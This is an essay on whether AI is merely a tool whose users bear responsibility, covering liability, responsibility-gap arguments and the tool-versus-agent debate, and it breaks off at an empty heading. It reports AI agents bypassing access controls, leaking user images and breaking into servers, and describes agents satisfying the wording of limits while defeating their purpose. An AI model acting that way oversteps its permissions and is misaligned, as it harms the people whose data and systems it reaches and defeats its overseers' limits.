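# The view that AI is only a tool and its users are responsible, and where it stops working

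## What the tool view claims, and the argument against it

The tool view of artificial intelligence is the position that an AI system is only an instrument and that its users bear full responsibility for what they do with it. This fits common sense, since we blame a person who misuses a hammer and not the hammer. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, reply that the view stops working once the possible damage exceeds anything the responsible person could repair or pay for, and once the threat of punishment no longer deters everyone. A legislature that accepts the tool view has little reason to regulate the companies that build AI, while one that rejects it has to decide what those companies must do before they release a model.

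Blaming the user works well in some cases. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and neither could the judge, Kevin Castel, who fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He faulted them for failing to check their filing and for standing by it when the court raised doubts, but he did not object to lawyers using AI for research. Even critics of the tool view accept this sort of outcome. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that blaming individual users mostly shields technology companies, but adds that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for false citations.

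The outcome seems right because the harm was some wasted hours, which money could cover, and because the people at fault had signed the work, could afford the fine and had careers to protect. They could also have avoided the problem by looking the cases up. The same verdict would be harder to reach in a case without these features.

### Four claims in one

People who say that AI is just a tool usually mean several things at once:

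1. An AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot itself deserve blame or owe anyone anything.
2. Some human always answers for what an AI system does.
3. That human is the user, who gave the system its task, and not the developer that trained it. (This is the user claim.)
4. Holding that human to account after the harm protects everyone else well enough. (This is the sufficiency claim.)

None of these follows from the one before it, and hardly anyone in the current debate argues for all four.

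The claim that AI is not a moral agent has the broadest support. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that current machines do none of this. She also holds that AI *should* stay firmly under human control. That is a demand, and makers could fail to meet it even if their machines lack agency in her sense. She takes no position on who should pay when they fail.

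Lawyers also deny that AI can be responsible, but for different reasons. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) presents an article by Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland, who regards "AI agent" as a technologist's term with no standing in the common law. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot give assent, hold property or bear responsibility in its own right. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, argues from social practice instead. She defines moral agents as those whom a society considers responsible for their actions, and says that they assign responsibility to one another, as peers, to uphold that society. She contrasts them with a parrot, which can take part in the moral life of a household but will never take part in human law. On Bryson's definition, the denial that AI can be responsible rests partly on a choice societies make. It may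 therefore be firmer as a rule than as a discovery about machines, since it does not depend on how capable they become.

The best-known statement of the idea is much older. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, attributes it to a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable," and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision." Only the first half matches the tool view. The second half is a rule to keep the machine out of the decision altogether, so it does not allow a manager to hand the decision over and take the blame later. If anything, it supports people who want restrictions in advance.

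A further claim is that some human is always responsible for what an AI does, and in 2026 writers mostly make it to criticise companies. onfocus' *AI and Trust* (2023), a blog post on an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reproduces a plain version: "there is always a human responsible for whatever the AI's behavior is." In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Wasserziehr calls AI a tool built by people with clear interests, and worries that the more the public humanises it, the more easily its creators dodge responsibility. *Humans must always be responsible for AI*, an October 2026 column in the Irish Times, places responsibility on the people who set the parameters for AI agents (systems that are given a goal and then choose and carry out the steps themselves), and faults the industry for blaming models that operate within parameters its own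 staff have set. According to an article AIhub published in August 2026, companies dodge responsibility by explaining a failure as "autonomous behavior", which sounds like a complete explanation but identifies nobody as responsible.

Hulio (2026), who runs an AI company, makes the sharpest argument for this claim in *Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage*. He was responding to disclosures by OpenAI that its agents had bypassed access controls during training and testing, and had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Hulio points out that people chose the agent's tools, set its permissions and authorised it to run, and that its unexpected conduct does not undo those choices. A company that says agents are known to ignore instructions cannot then use that fact as an excuse. This seems right, but it shows only that somebody made choices they can answer for.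 It is harder to show that somebody is always *to blame*, because philosophers describe "responsibility gaps", harms for which no human had the control or knowledge that blame requires.

### Why the user?

Companies and their critics disagree about the claim that users are responsible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom with AI and "trust them to be responsible with the tool." He was defending freedom of use, not proposing a rule about damages. Still, Maitra and colleagues think that in practice such trust leads people to blame misuse on the user's ethics and overlook the system's abilities and weak safeguards. They see the same shift of blame in ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Google tried a similar defence in Germany, but Schneier (2026)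 reports in *AI and Liability* that a court there rejected it and held the company liable for its AI search summaries.

There is still a good case for holding users responsible. The user picks the goal, knows the setting, and is often the only person who can catch an error before it matters. Bonderud describes an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising, admitted to looking at a phone, and police arrested him on suspicion of vehicular homicide. One could also blame Tesla, the engineers who wrote the software, or the regulator that let it onto the road, but holding the driver responsible at least makes someone accountable. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that sharing accountability among everyone often leaves no one accountable.

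The claim that the user is responsible has to change as the machine takes over more of the work. Wall Street Journal columnist Andy Kessler makes this point with cars in *The Real AI Fear* (2026). In a Level 2 car, the software steers but the driver must watch the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read a book until the car signals them to take over. Kessler expects courts to blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 crash. BMW and Mercedes both had German approval for Level 3, but paused it in 2026, citing costs. Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, though this is his interpretation of their motives. If he is right, the manufacturers do not expect users to be held responsible once they stop driving.

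Calling AI a tool also doesn't by itself show that its users are responsible, since makers of defective tools pay for injuries. Senator Hawley's office applied this reasoning to AI in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, which presents a bill that would classify AI systems as products. Parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and the office argued that they should be able to sue the maker of a chatbot too. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports polling in which American voters want to hold AI companies to high standards of liability, with little difference by party, race, sex or income.

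The Australian economist John Quiggin gives the fullest statement of the developer's side of the tool view. He wrote *We don't need to panic about AI* (Quiggin, 2026) after an AI agent breached the security of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In the 1960s, he recalls, "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse, until people learned to look for the bad data or the badly written program. He wants people to make the same adjustment now. If someone types "find Australian medicine statistics" into a chatbot and the result is a break-in, he argues, the fault lies with either the person who typed the prompt or the corporation that produced the software, not with the code, and whoever made the mistake should pay. If nobody can tell which of them it was, he would hold them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the full sum from either one and the two could then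 divide the cost between themselves.

Quiggin accepts that AI is not a moral agent and that some human is responsible for what it does. He rejects the claim that users alone are responsible, but he doesn't absolve them. His title refers to holding "creators" accountable, and he places most of his hopes in holding them accountable. He is also more pessimistic about the technology than most people who call AI a mere tool. He writes that nobody can inspect the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model to learn why it did something, and that an agent built to get around obstacles will treat its guardrails as more obstacles. Safety researchers say much the same. He concludes that companies will have to remove many of the powers that make agents useful, such as logging in with passwords or making payments, and that fear of having to pay damages will make them do it.

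That last step is a version of the sufficiency claim, with companies in the place of users. Kessler also holds it, and says more flatly that liability pushes companies towards safety better than regulation does. A general dislike of regulation is a separate position, though it is easily mistaken for this one. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Someone can want such rules because heavy ones cost too much, and have no view on whether lawsuits would work instead.

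### Four meanings of "responsible"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Being responsible for a harm may mean having caused it, as a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. It may mean deserving blame, which requires some knowledge and control. It may mean owing compensation, which a person can owe without being to blame, as when an employee drives a van into a wall and the employer has to pay for the damage. Or it may mean having a duty to prevent harm, as a lifeguard does even when every swimmer is safe.

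In the Avianca case, these meanings applied to the same few people. The lawyers submitted the false citations to the court, deserved the blame, paid the money and had a professional duty to check. In Quiggin's example, the person who asked for medicine statistics started the events, but probably deserves little blame for a break-in that nobody would expect from such a request. That person might still owe compensation under Quiggin's rule of joint liability. Whoever decided what the agent could reach and whoever secured the website had most of the power to prevent the break-in.

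The tool view's most damaging step is moving from blaming users for harm to making them responsible for preventing it. An arsonist deserves all the blame for a fire, but the building still needs sprinklers, and someone else has to install them. It is likewise consistent to say that a malicious user is wholly to blame for an AI-assisted attack and that the duty to prevent such attacks does not belong to users.

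Law reflects the difference in two kinds of measure, liability and prevention rules. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept punishment after it occurs. Prevention rules apply before any harm and include licences, tests, safeguards and limits on who gets access. The lawyers' fine was a form of liability, while the bar examination they had passed was a prevention rule. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes extending the licensing model to engineers who build commercial AI systems, partly because plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. Liability can also prevent harm, but only by making people afraid of the consequences, and only if they can bear those consequences and expect to face them.

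### The argument from the size of the harm

Safety researchers build their main objection on that limit. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The more capable an AI system is, the more damage a single user can do with it.
2. Beyond some size, no person can repair the damage or pay for it.
3. The threat of punishment does not deter everyone.
4. So, for harms of that size, protection has to come before the harm, and from those who are able to prevent it.

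Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* provides material for each step of the argument. Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning and chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that some thirty governments backed. His leading example of the damage one actor could do is biological weapons, which an attacker can develop in secret and release before defenders have found a cure. He also says that some outcomes, above all human extinction, would be so bad that society has to make their probability vanishingly small. No court could award damages after an extinction. Economists describe a milder and more common version of this problem, the "judgment-proof" defendant, who already owes more than he owns and so has little to fear from further liability.

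Deterrence fails to stop some attackers, who expect to die, do not care, or think nobody will catch them, and it fails to stop careless users, who never picture the harm. Bengio adds that it also fails with companies. He describes the risk of catastrophe as an externality, a harm that falls on everyone while the profit goes to the firm, and compares it with fossil fuels and with thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Developers also convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. An imperfect deterrent is good enough for ordinary harms, because society can tolerate the few people it does not stop, but it is not good enough when one failure could kill a very large number of people.

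Campaigners have turned this conclusion into legislative demands. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organisations asked the US Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. These rules would bind developers and aim to prevent harm. The letter cites "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

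None of the four steps requires AI to be more than a tool. A bomb is also a tool. It has no intentions, and whoever sets it off deserves the blame, but no state concludes that bombs may be sold freely as long as bombers are prosecuted afterwards. A person can therefore accept that AI is not a moral agent, that a human is always responsible for it, and even that this human is the user, and still reject the sufficiency claim. The same point applies to less dramatic tools. In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) grants that AI is a tool but objects to the phrase that usually follows, that what matters is how you use it. He observes that seatbelts save lives whether or not the driver is any good.

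The argument can fail in several places. Its first step is a factual claim about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner little that a library would not, AI has not changed the problem. The second step looks weaker if the developer is held responsible in place of the user, because a very large company can pay for a great deal of harm, and an insurer for more. The argument then applies only to harms too large for any company or insurer to cover, and someone has to show that those are likely enough to plan for. It is also uncertain whether anybody can prevent the harm. A developer can put safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, but it has far less control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter. Bengio notes that nobody can fix such a model after release when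 a new weakness turns up. Finally, the conclusion covers only harms above the threshold, so it is no reason to change how courts treat a lawyer who submits invented citations.

### The argument from lost control

Another objection to the tool view is that AI agents escape the control of the people who use them. It is often raised together with the objection about size, but it rests on different facts. The University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains why some loss of control is built into the product. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and leaves the rest to the car, since a taxi that needed instructions for every turn would be useless. The car must also swerve faster than it could consult anyone. Human oversight shrinks by as much as the system gains freedom to choose how to reach the user's goal.

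Bengio gives a reason to expect trouble in that gap. Suppose that a user gives an AI a goal, and its developer has described in ordinary language what it must not do. If the goal is hard to reach within those limits, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may settle on a reading of the limits that follows their wording but defeats their purpose. Nobody can write the limits out completely. Engineers also cannot simply remove the tendency, because they design how the system learns, not how it behaves. The worry became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems.

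This objection mainly weakens the claim that users are responsible, since it is hard to blame a user who neither chose nor foresaw the harmful step. It does less to weaken the claim that some human is responsible, because Hulio's reply still applies: somebody gave the agent its permissions. The objection also calls for a different remedy. Refusing dangerous requests and limiting access help against malicious users, but when an agent goes wrong during an innocent task, the remedy has to lie in how people build and supervise agents. An AI that always did exactly what its user wanted would end the worry about lost control, but it would be no safer when used by someone planning a mass poisoning.

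## Philosophical arguments about blame and control

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to collect public statistics on medicine use from a government website. When some of the tables do not load, the agent breaks in through a weakness in the server and copies the missing files, along with patients' private records. The user did not ask for this and learns about it from the news. The developer had trained the agent to refuse hacking requests and had tested it at length. This resembles the Medicare case that Quiggin discussed, except that here nobody was obviously careless. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone deserves blame in such cases.

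### The instrumental theory of technology

Philosophers call the idea behind the tool view the instrumental theory of technology. *Mind the gap* (Gunkel, 2017) explains it through two answers that Martin Heidegger thought everyone would give if asked what technology is: it is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. The two belong together because people choose ends and find the means to them. Andrew Feenberg called this the most widely accepted view of technology, and summarized it as the idea that tools are available to serve their users' purposes and have no values of their own. On this view, a corkscrew and a computer differ only in complexity, and anyone who blames the computer mistakes an object for an agent and excuses the people who built or used it. Helen Nissenbaum called the habit of excusing them "the computer as scapegoat".

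The theory that AI is only a tool is less specific than the claim that its users are responsible. As Gunkel states it, the responsible human may be the designer, the manufacturer or the end user. In the case of the server, the theory implies only that one of them must be responsible.

Gunkel thinks the theory works well for simple tools like garden hoses but badly for machines that learn. He borrows a distinction from Marx between a tool, which a worker uses, and a machine, which takes the worker's place. A self-driving car replaces the driver rather than the car. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that it would count the company's driving system as the "driver" under its rules, rather than anyone on board. Another of his examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which soon began posting racist messages it had picked up from users. Microsoft first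 blamed those users. It then apologised for failing to anticipate them, which is a narrower admission than taking responsibility for the messages.

Gunkel does not conclude that Tay was to blame. He complains that if developers must answer for whatever a learning system does, they may hold back new products, though he admits that this could be good, as it is with medicines. Even if it is a drawback of applying the theory, it gives no reason to think the theory false. A more damaging objection concerns what it takes to deserve blame.

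### Two conditions for blame

Most accounts of moral responsibility set a condition of knowledge and a condition of control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) say roughly that a person is responsible for an act and its outcome if she knew enough of the relevant facts and had enough control over what she did. Ignorance or lack of control excuses her only if it is not her own fault. For example, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the car, but we blame him for setting out exhausted.

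The user in the server case seems to meet neither condition. She did not know that the agent would break in, and she was not steering it when it did. (Criminal courts usually ask about intent as well, which she lacked.) She might still be to blame under the provisos, depending on what she should have known about such agents and how much access she gave this one.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

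Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines routinely fail in ways for which neither the maker nor the operator is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the maker's operating manual describes what the machine will do, which transfers control to the operator. A man who burns his house down with a candle he was using properly is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. Occasionally neither is responsible, as when a NASA technician steers a Mars rover from Earth, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute radio delay, and it drops into a hole. Society calls that an accident and absorbs the loss.

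Now let the rover learn. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses the record to choose its route. Again it drops into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was never part of the program. In steps, the argument runs:

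1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules of behaviour, in response to surroundings its maker cannot predict.
3. So the maker can neither foresee nor control the particular things it does.
4. The operator cannot either, because no manual lists them, and because the machine often works too fast, or knows too much that the operator does not, for anyone to supervise it.
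5. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error has to make errors. An elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower may leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, even if its maker has proved mathematically that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that morality and law will have to find a new way to deal with the gap.

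The argument only partly fits the server case. If the agent's underlying model stays fixed after release, the developer can test the version that people will use, which the rover's programmer could not do. Other parts of the argument still apply. A developer can find out what a neural network has learned only by trying it on examples, and nobody sees the agent work. Any manual will describe the agent as completing tasks online, which neither includes a break-in nor rules one out.

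The weak point is step 1, which does not settle whether people must foresee the particular act or only the kind of harm. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, and nobody excuses him for that. Matthias partly sees the problem. In a footnote he allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for *selling* such elevators without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. Several of the replies to him in effect expand that footnote. His own emphasis later moved in the same direction. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that society must confront large technology firms such as Google and Apple, as well as people rich enough to disregard the rules, to close the gap.

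### Sparrow on weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the designers, the machine and the officer who sent it into battle. He does not attribute the weapon's decisions to its designers, because they built it to decide for itself, and nobody can punish the machine. He allows that armies could insist on blaming the officer, but only by accepting that officers will sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concludes that it is unethical to deploy such weapons unless someone can answer for the lives they threaten.

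Matthias expects society to keep the machines and adapt its morals, whereas Sparrow would give up the machines to keep the morals. Sparrow's conclusion is therefore a prevention rule, and it rests on blame alone, without assuming that some harms are too large to repair. His argument is hard to extend to the server, because it seems that somebody should stand trial for a massacre, but this is much less clear for a copied database.

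The argument has trouble even with autonomous weapons, the case it was made for. The officer does control whether to send the weapon. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, also point out that when Sparrow later wrote about self-driving cars with a co-author, he accepted holding manufacturers responsible for crashes. They ask why designers can be responsible for what a car does but not for what a weapon does.

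### Partners or trained dogs

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed that the gap closes once we describe the machine's agency correctly. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) describes his view that a self-driving car has "supervised agency", meaning that it pursues a goal within certain rules while some authority, either the person on board or the company monitoring the car, can stop it or take over. Nyholm infers that the human and the machine are acting together, so we should ask who within the partnership is responsible. He compares them to an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult had the idea, supervises and could step in.

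Köhler accepts the verdict but rejects the reason for it. On the account of joint action that suits Nyholm best, two parties act together only if each intends that *they* do the thing, and both know this. A passenger intends to get home and uses the car to do it, while the car can do its job without any intention about the two of them. Köhler calls this the use of an instrument, though he grants that the car is a simple kind of agent, since it represents its surroundings and acts on goals. Dogs are also agents in this sense, and people have long used them as instruments.

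Established norms determine who is responsible when a trained animal hurts someone. Whoever trains a police dog has to train it properly for the job, make it controllable and warn the handler of the risks. The handler has to keep it away from bystanders and not use it where the danger is too great. If either of them fails to do this and the dog mauls somebody, whoever failed is responsible, even though nobody chose or predicted the attack. Köhler would hold AI developers to stricter norms than dog trainers, because they have more control over how their product behaves.

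This gives Köhler an answer to Matthias's argument about foresight. If nobody can predict what a system will do, using it where it might hurt someone is reckless, and the person who chose to use it is to blame for that choice. An unpredictable chess program is fine, because no move it makes can injure anyone. A system that is reliable but might still go wrong is like any other instrument that carries some risk. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm is an accident and nobody is responsible for it. Köhler doesn't see this as a responsibility gap, because he thinks nobody ought to be held responsible in such a case.

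On his account, blame for the server break-in depends on ordinary facts, such as whether the developer tested what the agent does when a page fails to load, whether the developer warned users, and whether the user handed over passwords that the task did not need. If no one acted wrongly, the break-in was an accident. This seems to me the most convincing reply to Matthias, because it bases blame on choices that people did control.

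Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke raise two objections. The first is that foreseeing a possible harm does not make a person responsible for it. For example, a tourist who knows that planes crash is not responsible for dying in a crash. But Köhler also considers how large the risk was and how bad the outcome, and the tourist is mainly endangering himself. The second objection is stronger. The comparison with dogs covers supervised machines, and a user who comes back an hour later to read the results is not much like a dog's handler. Dogs also differ from general-purpose agents in that people know roughly the worst a dog can do. There may be no good estimate of the worst an agent can do, and one is needed to say what counts as due care.

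Köhler's careful defence of treating AI as an instrument also implies that some harms are nobody's responsibility. Anyone who adopts this account has to give up the tool view's claim that some human is always responsible.

Nyholm has since accepted that gaps exist, at least in medicine. Lang and colleagues, including Nyholm, describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record than his own. The system is wrong, and the patient dies. Without the system, the radiologist would have trusted his first judgement. He is hard to blame because he had good reason to defer, and nobody can see why the system erred. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies to voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. They leave open whether this should extend beyond medicine. If it did,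 the developer in the server case would be expected to take responsibility for the break-in voluntarily, but the gap would remain if it declined.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that AI leaves more people responsible for harm than we can deal with, rather than too few, as the debate assumes. He understands responsibility as answerability, the duty to explain and justify oneself to the people one has harmed. For a person to be answerable for a harm, it is sufficient that she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

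Kiener's model is a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, having done nothing wrong. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would still wrong them. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow.

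When an AI system causes harm, many people are in the driver's position. Engineers, testers, safety consultants, interface designers and users all contribute something, and all have some duty to guard against the usual risks. Sharing responsibility does not reduce it, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer for the harm is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unfair.

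In the server case, the patients could ask the developer's engineers and testers for an explanation, and probably the user too. Whether they could ask her depends on whether a break-in is a risk normally associated with asking for statistics. A few years ago it surely was not. The answer is less certain now because agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and a user's obligations may grow as such incidents become common knowledge.

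Kiener's argument does show that a blameless person can still be answerable for a harm, but answerability is a fairly thin kind of responsibility. He separates it from blame and legal liability, and someone who shows that she took due care can escape both. He replies that once people have a fair practice of answering to each other, they will not need blame as well, except where the answers reveal a fault. That may satisfy a patient who wants to know how her records were exposed, but it does not help one who lost her job because of what was in them.

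### Lending a machine the right to act

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke come closest in this debate to the claim that users are responsible. They argue from political philosophy that citizens have a right to pursue their plans without interference only because they recognise the same right in others and accept blame or punishment if they violate it. A machine can do neither, so it has no right to act freely among people. Its user lends it that right and is responsible for what it does. On this view, responsibility is settled before the machine starts work, so no responsibility gap can arise afterwards.

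On one view, the user of an AI is like a manager who hires an analyst and gives her access to sensitive data. If she leaks it by mistake, the manager is responsible for having hired her and given her access. But the user's responsibility is limited, like that of a passer-by who helps an old man load a couch into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The passer-by bears some responsibility, but far less than the thief.

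So the user answers for the break-in, in this reduced sense. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect the objection that manufacturers will then grow careless. They reply that a negligent manufacturer remains responsible for its negligence, and that users who have to answer for their machines will buy safer ones. The second point assumes that buyers can tell which machines are safe. Unlike a manager, who can check an analyst's references, a user has little information beyond what the developer chooses to publish.

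A more basic difficulty is that the argument shows only that the machine's freedom to act must come from some human. The user claim requires that it come from the user alone, but the developer also released the agent to serve the developer's own aims, such as revenue. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also let "user" cover companies and states. If the firm that runs the agent on its own computers counts as a user, their position moves much closer to Quiggin's.

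The argument also requires a user to exist. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then breaks into a database, no user is left to hold responsible. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court might similarly seize the agent's funds, which would compensate victims, up to the amount the agent had earned, without settling who is to blame.

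### Whether "responsibility" is the right word

Another response to Matthias holds that much of the trouble comes from the word "responsibility", which covers several relations between people, much like the four meanings set out earlier. The word suggests one person answering to another, as a defendant answers to a judge, which does not suit a product that dozens of people built, sold, configured and used. On this view, a gap appears when we treat the machine as a sort of half-agent whose actions someone must answer for, and then find that no single person fits. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

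The advice is to replace the general question of who is responsible for the break-in with specific ones. Did the developer have a duty to limit what the agent could reach? Is the user blameworthy for leaving it unattended? Who owes the patients compensation, and who must now repair the server? This is an improvement because each question has an answer once the facts are known, and the answers may involve different people.

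More precise terms for responsibility do not remove the worry, because the answer to every specific question can still be no. The developer may have met its duties and the user may have had no warning, while the law requires payment only for carelessness. The patients would then have nobody to blame or sue, whether or not philosophers called this a gap. But separating blame from liability does make clear that a legislature could solve the patients' legal problem alone, by requiring the developer to pay whether or not it deserves blame.

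### Blame and repair

In a variant of the example, the server belongs to a hospital, the break-in shuts down its systems, and forty patients die. The user typed the same request, knew the same things and had the same power to stop the agent. For Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, she still answers in the same restricted way. Kiener's engineers and testers still owe an explanation, now to forty families. Köhler would demand more care wherever deaths were a foreseeable risk, but he would still ask whether people had taken that care.

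Suppose the tool view is right in this debate, and the user deserves full blame for all forty deaths. Her savings are the same as in the case where only a set of records was lost. The families can sue her but will recover very little, and no payment would bring anyone back. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew and controlled, which does not affect how much she can pay or whether the loss can be repaired. A complete answer to Matthias would therefore leave the sufficiency claim open. Testing that claim requires evidence about money and deterrence, which arguments about the conditions for blame do not provide.

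## Arguments about whether more capable AI remains a tool

The agent in the server example was able to break in only because it could act without asking anyone. A system that reported the missing tables and listed ways to get them would have left the decision to the user. Some researchers have proposed limiting AI to this advisory role however capable it becomes, so that it would still be accurate to call it a tool.

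In this debate, the difference between a tool and an agent is who chooses the steps. A person using a tool decides on every step that changes something in the world, even if the software suggested it, whereas an agent is given a goal and chooses and carries out the steps itself. This definition of agency requires less than Margaryan's, which includes forethought and reflection, so a system can be an agent in this sense without being a moral agent. The distinction is also a matter of degree. A program that drafts an email and waits for the user to click "send" is nearly a tool, but less so if the user clicks without reading.

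### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

The best-known proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the institute, a research charity that expected a superintelligent AI to reshape the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had and wanted to work out a safe goal beforehand. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goal, and he thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

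His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference from an agent as a difference in the second of two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data.
2. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

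If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can build software that only recommends the action. Karnofsky believed they could do this in nearly all existing software, and he expected advanced AI to be similar. He thought such a tool might misread a question, but he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, since it isn't instructed to carry out the action it recommends.

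Some people had objected to Karnofsky that teams competing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that a programmer that reckless would not bother with a theory of safe goals either, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His proposal therefore depends on such measures, because a tool stays a tool only if nobody reprograms it as an agent.

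Another objection is that a tool that ranks plans by how well they work will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. This is because, as *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out, a plan that people abandon halfway will not achieve its goal. The user still chooses, but from a list that the ranking has already filtered for appeal. This matters little for driving routes, which a driver can check on a map, but more for an economic policy or a drug design that the user cannot evaluate. Help with such problems is the main reason to want a very capable adviser.

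### Why agents may win

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, most of which he wrote before the language model GPT-3 came out. He argues that agents will outcompete tools on both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument is that waiting for a person to approve each step limits how much AI can speed up a process. If human checks take up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If checks take half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. In a business such as high-frequency trading, no firm could accept that limit while its rivals operated without human checks. Customers also want results more than advice. Gwern's example is that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good directions from Google Maps.

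He adds that human checks may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. The programs improved, and from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is easy to see in chess because every game has a winner. In most work, the rare disaster that a human check would have prevented does not show up in the daily results, and the harm may fall on strangers. Competition could therefore lead people to remove the human check before it is safe.

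Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they can act. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". To locate it to within a fraction ε of the line, the program needs on the order of 1/ε labelled points if it receives them at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can choose each point, because it can then halve the remaining interval each time. For an accuracy of one percent, that is roughly seven questions instead of a hundred. The Go program AlphaGo gained from acting in a similar way. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

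This second argument, about learning by acting, rules out a tool only where the system has to keep experimenting in the world after release. AlphaGo needed to act during training, but afterwards its owners could have had it display moves for a person to consider. Gwern also grants that regulation and fear of very large losses may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

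K. Eric Drexler took the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He described general intelligence as a collection of services, each built for a task, and gave language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler thinks narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The two disagree about what customers will pay for, and the products on sale provide some evidence.

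### What training selects

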